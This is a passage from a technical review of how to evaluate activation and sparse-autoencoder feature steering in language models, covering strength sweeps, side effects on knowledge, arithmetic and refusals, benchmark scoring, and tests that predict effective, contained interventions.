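1. Fix every detail of the intervention except its strength: the layer, the formula (addition or clamping) and the tokens it applies to.
2. Choose a range of strengths that includes zero.
3. Run the model at each strength on the same prompts. Measure the target behaviour, unrelated abilities, fluency, and behaviours that ought to stay put.
4. Do the same with a random control feature, and with a prompt that simply asks for the behaviour.
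5. Choose the best strength on half of the prompts and report results from the other half.
6. Read a sample of the outputs at that strength.

Reading the trial transcripts matters because counting behaviours may not reveal why they changed. For example, steering with Anthropic's "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced credential searches, often because the model refused.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, ran trials of this kind for 23 methods on the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They tried up to 14 strengths per method and tracked eleven side effects:

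| Group | Measures |
| --- | --- |
| Language quality | Fluency |
| Abilities | Relevance of the answer, exact instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding |
| Safety and reliability | Harmful requests answered, harmless requests refused, truthfulness, two measures of social bias |

They divide each loss by the range of its measure, so 0.10 means a loss of a tenth of the range, and average the eleven results. The average is useful for comparing methods, but it can hide a large loss on one measure. If steering raised refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 68% and changed nothing else, the average loss would be only 0.62/11, or about 0.06. When deciding whether to approve a method, it is safer to set a separate limit for each measure.

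A single ability test can also miss side effects. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ablated a large random set of features in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as a control. Accuracy fell only from 69% to 68% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but from 70% to 38% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps.

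Nobody can list in advance every behaviour that an intervention should leave unchanged. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measures how steering one safety behaviour shifts others, across nine areas that include refusal, hallucination and bias. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviours on three models and finds that side effects are widespread and often asymmetric. Steering toward behaviour A may strengthen B, while steering toward B weakens A, so an engineer can learn little about the effects of steering toward one from a trial of the other.

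The prompts should also resemble the intended use. When Yang and colleagues tested the smaller Gemma with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts instead of English ones, most methods kept most of their intended effect. But the answers lost more relevance than in English for 11 of the 13 methods, and more fluency for 9.

Using the same prompts with and without steering makes small losses much easier to detect. Suppose the unsteered model gets 350 of 500 questions right, and steering turns 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. The net loss is 4 percentage points. If the engineer compares the two accuracies as though they came from separate sets of questions, the 95% margin is about 6 points, and the loss looks like noise. With paired answers, the standard error is

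√(30 + 10 − 20²/500) / 500 ≈ 1.25 percentage points

and the margin is about 2.5 points, so the loss is probably real. Rare side effects need more prompts. If steering causes no new refusals on 250 harmless requests, the true rate of new refusals could still be 1.2%, by the 3/N rule for features that never fire.

### Finding a usable range of strengths

The lower end of the range is the weakest setting at which the target behaviour clearly changes more than it does with the random control. The upper end is the strongest setting at which every side effect stays within its limit. If the lower end is above the upper end, the feature has no usable range.

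Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to find such a range. Researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, drawn from the model's 34-million-feature dictionary, testing each at nine strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, accuracy on MMLU stayed close to normal for all 29 features. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable.

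Within this range, some features had the effects expected from their labels. Raising a "multiple perspectives" feature from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the overall bias score by about 3%, without hurting accuracy on the bias benchmark. Other features had unexpected effects. Raising a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration itself raised it by 3.9%.

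The range from −5 to 5 was safe for general knowledge but not for political opinions. The numbers are rough because the team estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples and used only multiple-choice questions. The team also applied steering to both the user's question and the model's answer, which may have added side effects.

There is no reason to expect the range of −5 to 5 to work elsewhere, because strength units differ between studies. Coherence can also drop sharply as strength increases. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 responses from Qwen3.5-27B were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. That experiment steered with differences between average activations, not SAE features. Testing only strengths 1 and 5 would not have shown where the text broke down. The limits can also differ by sign. *Steering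 at the Source* (2026) found that text broke down sooner when steering amplified a personality trait than when it suppressed one.

### A refusal feature that damaged arithmetic

The refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini shows what happens when the range is empty, or close to it. O'Brien and colleagues clamped it to 10 and to 12, and compared both settings with a system prompt (a standing instruction) that told the model to consider safety before answering:

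| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

An engineer who could accept a loss of at most five points on MMLU would have to reject both clamp values. With the clamp at 12, the model's score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

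O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered model lost accuracy without refusing any of the test questions. On MMLU, it chose answer C much more often than any other. When they amplified a feature for Western philosophy, accuracy could fall even further than with the refusal feature, so the damage didn't depend on steering toward safety. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with a refusal feature had a similar side effect. It raised refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 80% but lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%.

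The benefit also depended on the test. On a second benchmark, where the unsteered model already refused 90.5% of harmful requests, the stronger clamp added only 3.5 points and raised refusals of harmless requests from 21.6% to 45.6%. The clamp cut the average success rate of multi-turn attacks from 56% to 33%, while the system prompt cut it to 29%.

These results come from one layer and a fairly small dictionary of 24,576 features. O'Brien and colleagues thought that a larger dictionary might allow more precise steering. They also suggested steering only when a classifier is unsure about a request, which would leave most harmless requests unsteered.

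*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) later found similar losses, including in a larger model, when testing a tool that selects and steers features automatically. Accuracy fell from 66% to 46% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 87% to 73% on a 70-billion-parameter one, and the answers became less coherent. Simple prompting changed the behaviour only modestly but didn't reduce accuracy. The study covers a single steering tool and benchmark, so it doesn't show that every feature causes these losses when steered.

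### How garbled text passes for success

An automatic judge may label text "unsafe" even when it is too garbled to help anyone. Luo and colleagues saw this while studying interventions that weaken refusal. They count an output as harmful only if a judge labels it unsafe *and* it passes simple coherence checks on length, variety of words, share of letters and repeated phrases. One author read 30 outputs that the judge had labelled unsafe but the checks had rejected, and all 30 were meaningless. Of 30 outputs from a weaker setting that had passed both tests, 25 were harmful.

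The checks still miss a lot. In one setting on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, one judge rated 48% of outputs as coherent and harmful. A second judge, which checks whether the output carries out the request, put the figure at 1%. The two judges were much closer on larger models. Anyone who tested only the small model with only the first judge would have badly misunderstood the intervention.

When the aim is to *increase* refusal, garbled text misleads in the opposite direction. A model that produces nonsense never answers a harmful request, so the count of harmful answers drops to zero and the intervention looks perfect. In the Qwen sweep above, a count of harmful responses at strength 5 would be low mainly because only four responses made sense. In a trial of a refusal feature, an output should count as a success only if it is a readable refusal.

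Standard quality measures can detect a breakdown too late. *Steering at the Source* reports that an instruction-following benchmark missed the early stages of the breakdown in Qwen2.5-7B, and that perplexity did not fully track it. A better safeguard is to have a judge rate coherence directly and a person read the text.

### AxBench and its verdict on SAEs

*AxBench* builds the requirement for readable text into its score. A judge model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

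score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples from Gemma 2. With a "China" feature amplified, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. Its ratings were 2, 0 and 1, so it scored 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1. With an "alcohol" feature amplified, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about drinking. Its ratings were 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5.

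The second example also shows that *AxBench* rewards working a concept into answers where it doesn't belong. That is a fair test of control, but few people would want to deploy a model that answers this way. The score also doesn't measure knowledge, arithmetic or safety, so a good score doesn't replace the rest of the trial.

The benchmark covers 500 concepts, with ten instructions for each. It uses five to choose among 14 strengths and the other five for the final score. These are the averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models:

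| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 |

Choosing the feature that best detected the concept did not help, which fits the evidence that detecting a concept and producing it are separate abilities. The low scores are partly due to the labels, as acknowledged in the benchmark paper, because the automatic pipeline that generated them tends to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Arad and colleagues later raised the average by filtering features by output score.

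Jørgensen and Hansen's May 2026 reply replaces the labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched each feature to the user-chosen tag that best fitted its activity. After dropping rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best pairs for each site. With tags from several of the sites, steering the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*.

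The claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" is true only of some baselines. An SAE score near LoRA's would beat the difference between average activations, but prompting still scored higher. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because LoRA's score comes from the old concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, probably because "baseball" is an easier target than many automatic labels, and LoRA might have improved too.

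The choice of strength probably explains little of the gain. Jørgensen and Hansen also stress that they chose a strength for each feature, and describe *AxBench* as using one strength for all, but the *AxBench* paper says that it chose a strength for each concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen ran their procedure on random features with the old labels, the scores stayed close to the original ones, so better labels and better selection are the likelier cause. The method did not transfer to Llama 3.1 8B, which they could not steer well.

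Some of the zeros may be the judge's mistakes. When steered with an "ornithology" feature, the model described Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches, and the judge rated the concept as absent. In a check on 30 outputs, the ratings from *AxBench*'s judge correlated with people's ratings about as well as people's ratings correlated with one another, but both correlations were below 0.6. An engineer should have people rate some of the outputs before relying on small differences in score.

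Prompting also did better in Yang and colleagues' broader trials. Any activation-steering method they tested that expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt also had a larger average side effect. This result held in more than 99.8% of cases when they weighted the eleven side effects at random, and in about 90% when they gave a few side effects most of the weight. Neither of their two SAE methods improved the *AxBench* score by as much as 0.1 on the smaller Gemma, though these methods also relied on the old concept list.

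Prompts have side effects as well. The system prompt for Phi-3 Mini tripled refusals of harmless requests, and in preliminary tests Anthropic found that prompts were about as prone to off-target effects as features were. But a prompt is very easy to try, so there is little reason to use a feature to control behaviour if it can't outperform a prompt in the same trial.

### Comparing sparse and dense steering fairly

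The other natural alternative is dense steering, which adds a direction computed directly from the activations, such as the average activation on refused requests minus the average on answered ones. It needs labelled examples but no SAE. Supporters of SAEs hope that editing a few features will disturb the model less than dense steering does.

A comparison at one arbitrary strength can't settle this. If the SAE intervention is weaker, it will probably preserve more abilities simply because it does less. Luo and colleagues therefore match the two methods in several ways:

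- **Equal effect:** choose strengths that change the target behaviour by the same amount, then compare the losses.
- **Equal size:** choose strengths that change the activations by the same proportion of their length, then compare both the effects and the losses.
- **Same place:** make both edits at the same layer, and ideally within the directions that the chosen SAE features span.

Matching the layers edited turned out to matter most. A total change of 0.42 could mean 0.42 at one layer or 0.01 at each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Editing SAE features at one layer seemed to reduce refusal more, relative to the size of the change, than dense steering across all layers. When both methods acted on the same layer, dense steering had the larger effect at every size tested. Luo and colleagues still conclude that sparse edits are better for removing a behaviour, but that conclusion rests on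 comparisons with all-layer steering, including those on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B.

They also tested the direction that a safety team would want, adding refusal to the nine-billion-parameter model. Without steering, it answered 91% of the harmful requests and solved 70% of the GSM8K problems:

| Relative size of change | Harmful answered, dense | Harmful answered, SAE | GSM8K, dense | GSM8K, SAE |
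| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.24 | 36% | 17% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.30 | 29% | 12% | 68% | 40% |
| 0.42 | 18% | 5% | 68% | 14% |
| 0.47 | 14% | 0.4% | 68% | 4% |

For changes of the same size, amplifying SAE features suppressed harmful answers more than dense steering did, but dense steering preserved more mathematical ability when both methods suppressed harmful answers by about the same amount. To bring harmful answers down to 17 or 18%, dense steering needed a change of 0.42 and left the GSM8K score at 68%. The SAE features needed a change of only 0.24, but the score fell to 51%. The text stayed coherent in both cases, so the model had lost mathematical ability rather than the ability to write.

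The smaller edit therefore did more damage, so the size of an edit is a poor substitute for measuring its side effects. The experiment covers one model, and the SAE intervention amplified a group of features together, so a well-chosen single feature might do better. Luo and colleagues report same-layer controls only for reducing refusal, and the comparison above doesn't include refusals of harmless requests, where dense steering could also do damage.

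An SAE can also help without supplying the steering direction. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) use an SAE to measure which features become more or less active in text from a steered model. They then construct a steering vector meant to change the chosen feature and as few others as possible.

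## Which tests predict an effective and contained intervention

Behavioural trials are slow. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, measuring how well 100 features of one dictionary steer a model took 15 to 23 hours on two GPUs, while computing explanation scores for a dictionary took about 10 minutes. Faster tests could save most of that time, but only if they predict the results of a trial.

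An intervention is effective if it produces the intended change, and contained if it leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. Nearly all the evidence on tests that are easy to run is about predicting effectiveness. The main exception is Duan's study, which counts side effects inside the model rather than in the text it generates.

### Explanation scores are a weak guide to steering

The researchers behind *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* trained 90 SAEs on the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and on Qwen2.5 3B. They used five designs at six sparsity levels for each model. For every SAE, they averaged the explanation scores of 100 random features and the *AxBench* steering scores of the same features. They then compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's rank correlation, which (leaving ties aside) is

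τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

The result was 0.298, so choosing the SAE with the higher explanation score from a random pair of these SAEs would give the better one for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Part of this correlation may come from sparsity, because explanation scores tended to fall as more features were active per token. When the researchers compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, the average correlation was 0.165, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.36. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, though each figure comes from only 15 SAEs.

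The scoring method should also produce some correlation. The steering judge rates how well the text expresses the feature's written explanation, so a wrong explanation lowers both scores. A correlation of 0.298 is low given this overlap.

A correlation between dictionaries also doesn't help an engineer choose a feature within one. Steering only with the 10% of features that had the highest explanation scores lowered the average steering score by 35% on the smaller Gemma and 19% on the larger one, but raised it by 10% on Qwen.

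The scores for individual features were crude, however. Each score was based on 14 passages, four chosen because the feature was active in them and ten chosen at random, so a judge that always answers "inactive" would score about 0.71. For a feature with a true accuracy of 0.85, the standard error is about 0.10, so chance must have decided many of the places in the top 10%. The experiment is good evidence against choosing steering features by a standard explanation score, but weaker evidence against using a score based on a hundred passages or more.

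### Δ Token Confidence

The same researchers proposed a measure that looks only at what a feature does to the next-token probabilities. If p₁ to pₖ are the k highest probabilities, token confidence is

C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k

A lower C means a more confident model, despite the name. Δ Token Confidence is C with the feature amplified minus C without amplification. The researchers used k = 1, an amplification factor of ten and a single prompt, "From my experience,".

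Suppose the most likely next token has a probability of 0.20, so that C is 1.61. If amplifying one feature raises the top probability to 0.60, C falls to 0.51 and Δ is −1.10. If amplifying another lowers the top probability to 0.05, C rises to 3.00 and Δ is +1.39. Both features would be candidates, because the researchers looked for extreme values in either direction.

Unlike the output score, this measure needs no list of words that the feature is supposed to promote, so it can detect effects that later layers create. But it misses a feature that replaces one top-ranked token with another of the same probability. The paper describes the amplified run in two ways, with the other features unchanged and with them set to zero, so anyone who reimplements the measure should check the released code.

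These are the average steering scores, on *AxBench*'s scale from 0 to 2:

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The 52.52% gain over the output score that the paper reports is a difference in percentage points. Selecting by Δ Token Confidence raised the unselected scores by 146%, 133% and 104%, while selecting by output score raised them by 75%, 70% and 80%, an average difference of 52.5 points. Calculated directly from the scores in the table, the gains over the output score are 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average.

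Even that figure may be too high. The researchers formed several sets of features from the extremes of the ranking, some with as few as one feature, steered with each set and kept the best one for each SAE. The best of several small sets will usually beat the overall average even if the ranking contains no information. Repeating the procedure with a random ranking would show how much of the gain comes from picking the best set. All the scores in the table are far below the 0.894 that prompting reached on *AxBench*'s own list of concepts.

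Among the features selected this way, the correlation between explanation scores and steering fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 2025 version of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reported −0.07, but it compared explanation scores with each SAE's percentage gain, which favours SAEs that start from a low score. The near-zero result may partly reflect noise, since each SAE's score after selection can depend on very few features. In TopK SAEs, the correlation was still 0.47. So explanation scores add little once an engineer has looked at the output, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that interpretable features are worse for steering.

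The study's only measure of containment is *AxBench*'s rating of whether the answer is relevant to the instruction. This rating stayed close to its level without selection. The researchers did not test knowledge, arithmetic or refusals. A feature that greatly changes next-token probabilities on a neutral prompt could plausibly disturb much else, and Δ Token Confidence doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones.

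### Why activations alone cannot settle the effect

Engineers often look for features whose activity correlates with a behaviour, such as those that are more active when the model answers correctly. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such evidence can leave both the size and the sign of an intervention's effect undetermined.

Suppose, for example, that activations have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and that on three prompts they are (1, 3), (2, 3) and (4, 3). The model's outputs on these prompts are 1, 2 and 4. The formulas x₁ and x₁ − 5(x₂ − 3) both fit these outputs perfectly. But adding the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the activations raises the output by 0.6 under the first formula and lowers it by 3.4 under the second. No correlation or statistical test on the three prompts can distinguish the two formulas, because x₂ is the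 same in all three.

The proof applies to directions along which the prompts don't vary, which are common in small samples. Guo and colleagues evaluated effects in groups of at most eleven prompts, whose activations can differ along at most ten directions. Almost all of a typical steering vector lay outside those directions. A larger and more varied set of prompts would leave fewer directions without variation.

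Anyone with access to the model's weights can fill the gap with a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation coordinate changes. In the example, the gradient is (1, 0) for the first formula and (1, −5) for the second, and multiplying it by the direction gives 0.6 and −3.4. In general, the predicted effect of an edit Δ is

attribution = average over prompts of (Δ · gradient of the output)

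One backward pass per prompt yields the gradient, which an engineer can then combine with every decoder direction in the dictionary.

Activation data can mislead even when every coordinate varies. Suppose two coordinates are always equal and the model uses only the second. A line that predicts the output from the first coordinate has a slope of 1, yet changing the first coordinate does nothing. Guo and colleagues proved that the gap between such a fitted prediction and the attribution always splits into three parts:

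- **Curvature:** the slope across prompts differs from the model's local sensitivity on each prompt.
- **Omitted variables:** other activations move together with the feature in the data but stay put during the intervention, as in the example of the two equal coordinates.
- **Varying edits:** an ablation removes more where the feature is more active, and the model may be more or less sensitive in those places. This part is zero for steering with a fixed vector.

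They measured the gap in GPT-2, the two smaller Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and subtracting two-digit numbers. The outcome was the log-probability of the right answer. For small steering steps, the attribution matched the measured effect almost exactly, while the fitted slopes were typically more than a hundred times too large.

When ablating a single feature changed the answer's probability, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The fitted line was right in 17 to 35%. This is below the 50% expected by chance because a prediction of zero counted as wrong, and the line predicted zero whenever a feature was inactive on the final token, the only token it used. Lines fitted to the average over all tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects.

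Attribution was also better for choosing features. Guo and colleagues used each method to choose up to ten features per task, then ablated each set together on new prompts. For every combination of model and task, ablating the features chosen by attribution had a larger effect than ablating those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the fitted slope. On three of the four models, it also had a larger effect than ablating those chosen by a more elaborate activation-based method.

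The gradient describes the effect of small changes, so its predictions become less accurate as steering gets stronger. When the researchers steered each feature at its highest observed activation, the gradient still predicted the correct sign of the effect for nearly all features. At five times that strength, the prediction was off by more than half for most of them. Steering experiments often go beyond a feature's natural range, so an engineer should use the attribution to rank candidates and measure the final effect directly.

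The study measured only the answer's probability, so it doesn't show whether the larger effects were also contained. The calculation would work just as well for outputs that should stay fixed, such as the probability of a correct answer to an arithmetic question. An engineer could use it to look for features with a high attribution for the target and low attributions for everything else, but this use is untested.

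### Forecasting consistency and side effects

Duan tried to predict containment from a feature's properties before any steering. The study covers 300 features in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a public dictionary for each model. Duan added each feature's decoder direction with a strength of 1 at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some were chosen at random, and in others the feature was weakly active or inactive.

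Duan's main outcome measure for consistency is the unsigned version of effect consistency, which is high when the logit changes in different passages lie along one line, even if they point opposite ways. The main measure for side effects is the average number of later features (from a dictionary for a deeper layer) that an intervention changes by more than 0.05, divided by the average length of the logit change. For example, an intervention that changes 12 later features on average and produces logit changes with an average length of 4 has 3 side effects per unit of effect.

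The predictors fall into four groups:

- **Geometry:** the lengths of the feature's encoder weights and decoder direction, the angle between the two, and crowding, which is the average absolute cosine between the decoder direction and its nearest neighbours.
- **Activation:** density, the average and maximum activation, and how evenly the activity is spread over passages.
- **Co-activation:** how many other features are active at the same time.
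- **Direct effect on the logits:** the size and concentration of the logit changes that the decoder direction would cause if no later layer altered it.

A linear regression combined the predictors, and Duan tested it on features left out of the fitting. For the main comparison, Duan left out the predictors based on activation strength. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values for two of the eight outcomes that Duan predicted in this way, and the average gain over a prediction from density alone for all eight:

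| Setting | Signed consistency | Number of later features changed | Average gain over density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | +0.39 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | +0.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | +0.45 |

Density alone barely predicted these two outcomes, with correlations from −0.05 to 0.14 in the three smaller models. Duan had already excluded features that were almost always or almost never active, so density may still be useful for removing extreme cases, but it doesn't help rank the features that remain.

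The count of changed features isn't divided by the size of the effect. A stronger intervention will also change more later features, so the regression may partly be predicting strength. Duan retested the consistency predictors after removing the influence of effect size and activation strength. They still worked on GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.56. On Gemma, the correlation was 0.24 for signed consistency and about zero for unsigned consistency.

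The most useful test was a trial run of the whole screening procedure. Duan fitted the regression on some features, used it to rank the others by predicted consistency and side effects, and took the top and bottom 25 to 32 features with a similar predicted effect size. Duan then steered with both groups in new passages:

| Setting | Consistency, top group | Consistency, bottom group | Side effects per unit, top group | Side effects per unit, bottom group |
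| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | **0.610** | 0.538 | **3.49** | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | **0.879** | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | **0.433** | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | **0.209** | 0.281 |

Bold figures mark a statistically significant advantage for the top group. Screening improved both outcomes on GPT-2, only consistency on Pythia, and only side effects on Gemma and Llama. The Llama result is the most encouraging, with 26% fewer side effects per unit at nearly the same effect size. On GPT-2, the reduction in side effects isn't significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple comparisons.

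The improvement on Gemma is only 4%, and the top group's effects were also 1.5% larger, which by itself lowers the ratio. Without screening, an engineer would realistically pick a random feature, not one from the bottom group. Gemma's top group had almost the same side effects per unit as random features (0.433 compared with 0.434). On GPT-2, the top group had 3.49 and random features had 3.83, but the difference wasn't significant. In these two models, then, screening helped at most to avoid the features with the worst side effects. It did more for consistency on GPT-2, where the top group beat random features by a small but significant 0.03.

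The top group can also score poorly in absolute terms. On Gemma and Llama, even the features with the best predictions had a consistency of about 0.2, which means that the logits changed in very different directions from one passage to the next.

On GPT-2, the advantage in consistency held at intervention strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, but the advantage in side effects was no longer significant at 2. All of these interventions changed the activation at a single token, whereas an engineer who steers a chatbot usually changes the activations at every token of the answer.

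The best predictor also differed between models. Crowding was the best single predictor on GPT-2, the size of the direct logit effect best predicted side effects on Pythia and Llama, and the length of the encoder weights best predicted signed consistency on Gemma. When Duan switched Llama to a dictionary four times as large, the regression still predicted the outcomes fairly well, but screening now improved consistency instead of side effects and relied on different predictors. For each new dictionary, an engineer would therefore have to steer with a few hundred features and refit the regression. That is worthwhile if the engineer expects to use many of the dictionary's features, but for a handful of candidates it is simpler to measure side effects directly.

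### Crowded features need less force

Crowding also predicts how strongly a feature must be steered to change the model's behaviour. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) selected features related to refusal and steered with each at strengths from 0.25 to 20. They recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by at least 10 percentage points. They measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours.

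In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, more crowded features tended to need less steering strength to reach the threshold. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, among the 73 features that reached the threshold. In Gemma 2 2B, it was −0.288 in layer 20 and −0.512 in layer 22, but not significant in layer 24, where steering often broke the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was about −0.2. In Qwen3-8B, crowding didn't predict the required strength among features that reached the threshold, and the features that never reached it tended to be more crowded.

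The likely reason is that decoder directions overlap. Steering along one also pushes the model along its neighbours, and neighbours that promote refusal help reach the threshold. In layer 20 of the larger Gemma, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features.

In one dictionary for the smaller Gemma, crowding predicted the strength a feature needed better than a small behavioural test did. Its correlation with that strength was −0.435, compared with −0.339 for the change in refusals at a strength of 1. But crowding only helps to rank features. It explained almost none of the variation in the strengths themselves, partly because the coarse grid put most features at 2, 3 or 5. The measurements were also rough, because refusals were identified by keywords, which caught only 57.5% of them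 in a check.

Khan and colleagues did not measure off-target effects. A feature that raises refusals of harmful requests at a low strength may raise refusals of harmless ones just as quickly.

Duan found that crowding in GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.466 with the number of later features that an intervention changed. In Pythia-70M, crowded features had less consistent effects (correlation −0.360). Together with the results on steering strength, this suggests that features that are easier to steer may be harder to contain, because the neighbours that help an intervention reach its target may also spread its effects. This is an inference from separate studies, since nobody has yet measured both ease of steering and containment on the same features.

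It is tentative for two reasons. The strongest results come from different models. On the smaller Gemma, which both studies used, the layers differed, and in Duan's tests crowding alone correlated with the number of changed features at only 0.17.

The other reason is that Duan steered with every feature at the same strength, while an engineer would use less strength for a feature that needs less. Suppose a crowded feature changes 12 later features per unit of strength and an isolated one changes 8. If the number grows in proportion to strength, and the crowded feature needs a strength of 2 while the isolated one needs 5, the totals are 24 and 40, so the crowded feature would be better contained. If the required strengths were 4 and 5, the totals would be 48 and 40, and the conflict would remain because the crowded feature would be less contained.

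Khan and colleagues propose a future experiment that would settle this by measuring side effects at each feature's own minimum effective strength. Until that is done, crowding is a reason to start with low strengths and check related behaviours carefully, but not to reject a feature, especially since Lim and colleagues found that crowded features are more likely to reappear under retraining.

### Stable dictionaries and steering

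The best evidence that seed stability predicts effectiveness comes from Jedryszek and Crook, who added a weight penalty to SAEs for Pythia-70M. The penalty raised the share of surviving features that reappeared across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%, and steering success roughly doubled among features with valid explanations. Average explanation scores hardly changed, so a test based on them would have missed the improvement.

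The correlation between explanation scores and steering success rose from 0.060 to 0.144, which is still too low to be much use for choosing a feature. The significance tests appear to treat three texts steered with the same feature as independent, which would overstate how certain the increase is.

None of this shows that a stable feature is safe, because Jedryszek and Crook compared two dictionaries rather than stable and unstable features within the same dictionary. If 35% of the features in the penalised dictionary are stable and 13% of steered texts are successes, all the successes could come from the unstable 65%. That is unlikely, but the published comparison can't rule it out.

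The penalty also made the dictionary much smaller, and Jedryszek and Crook suggest that steering improved because fewer redundant directions remained to interfere. A better dictionary size may therefore have improved both stability and steering success, without one causing the other.

The judge rated only whether the steered text was closer to the feature's concept than the unsteered text, so side effects were not measured. Steering with a stable refusal feature could still damage the model's arithmetic. Stable features might even have more side effects than unstable ones, if the features found with every seed are the ones the model uses most widely, but no study has tested this.

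A direct test would take features with known reappearance rates from a single dictionary, match stable and unstable ones for density and activation strength, and run the same behavioural trial on both groups. The dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained with 96 seeds would be suitable, but they come from GPT-2, which is too weak for most tests of refusal or reasoning.

### The evidence for each test

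The figures in the table below aren't directly comparable. A Kendall correlation of 0.30 corresponds to roughly 0.43 on the Spearman scale that Duan and Khan and colleagues use, and the explanation-score result compares whole dictionaries, while most of the others compare features. None of these studies ran both the quick tests and a full behavioural trial on the same set of features. Doing so on about 200 features would be enough to estimate each test's correlation with side effects to within about 0.14.

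| Test | What it predicts | Models | How strongly | What nobody has measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation density | Almost nothing, once extreme features are gone | GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B | Correlations from −0.05 to 0.14 with consistency and number of later features changed | Link with behavioural side effects |
| Seed stability | Steering success of a dictionary | Pythia-70M | Success rose from 6.3% to 13.0% in the more stable dictionary | Whether stable features steer better, or with fewer side effects, than unstable ones in the same dictionary |
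| Matches in dictionaries of other sizes and designs | Unknown | None | Unknown | Link with steering success or side effects |
| Explanation score | Steering score of a dictionary | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Qwen2.5 3B | Kendall correlation of 0.30, or 0.08 after selection by Δ Token Confidence | Side effects, and whether a more precise score would help to choose single features |
| Output score | Steering score | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Qwen2.5 3B | Scores rose by 70 to 80% | Effects of the selected features on unrelated abilities and refusals |
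| Δ Token Confidence | Steering score | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Qwen2.5 3B | Scores rose by 104 to 146%, partly because the researchers kept the best set | Effects of the selected features on unrelated abilities and refusals |
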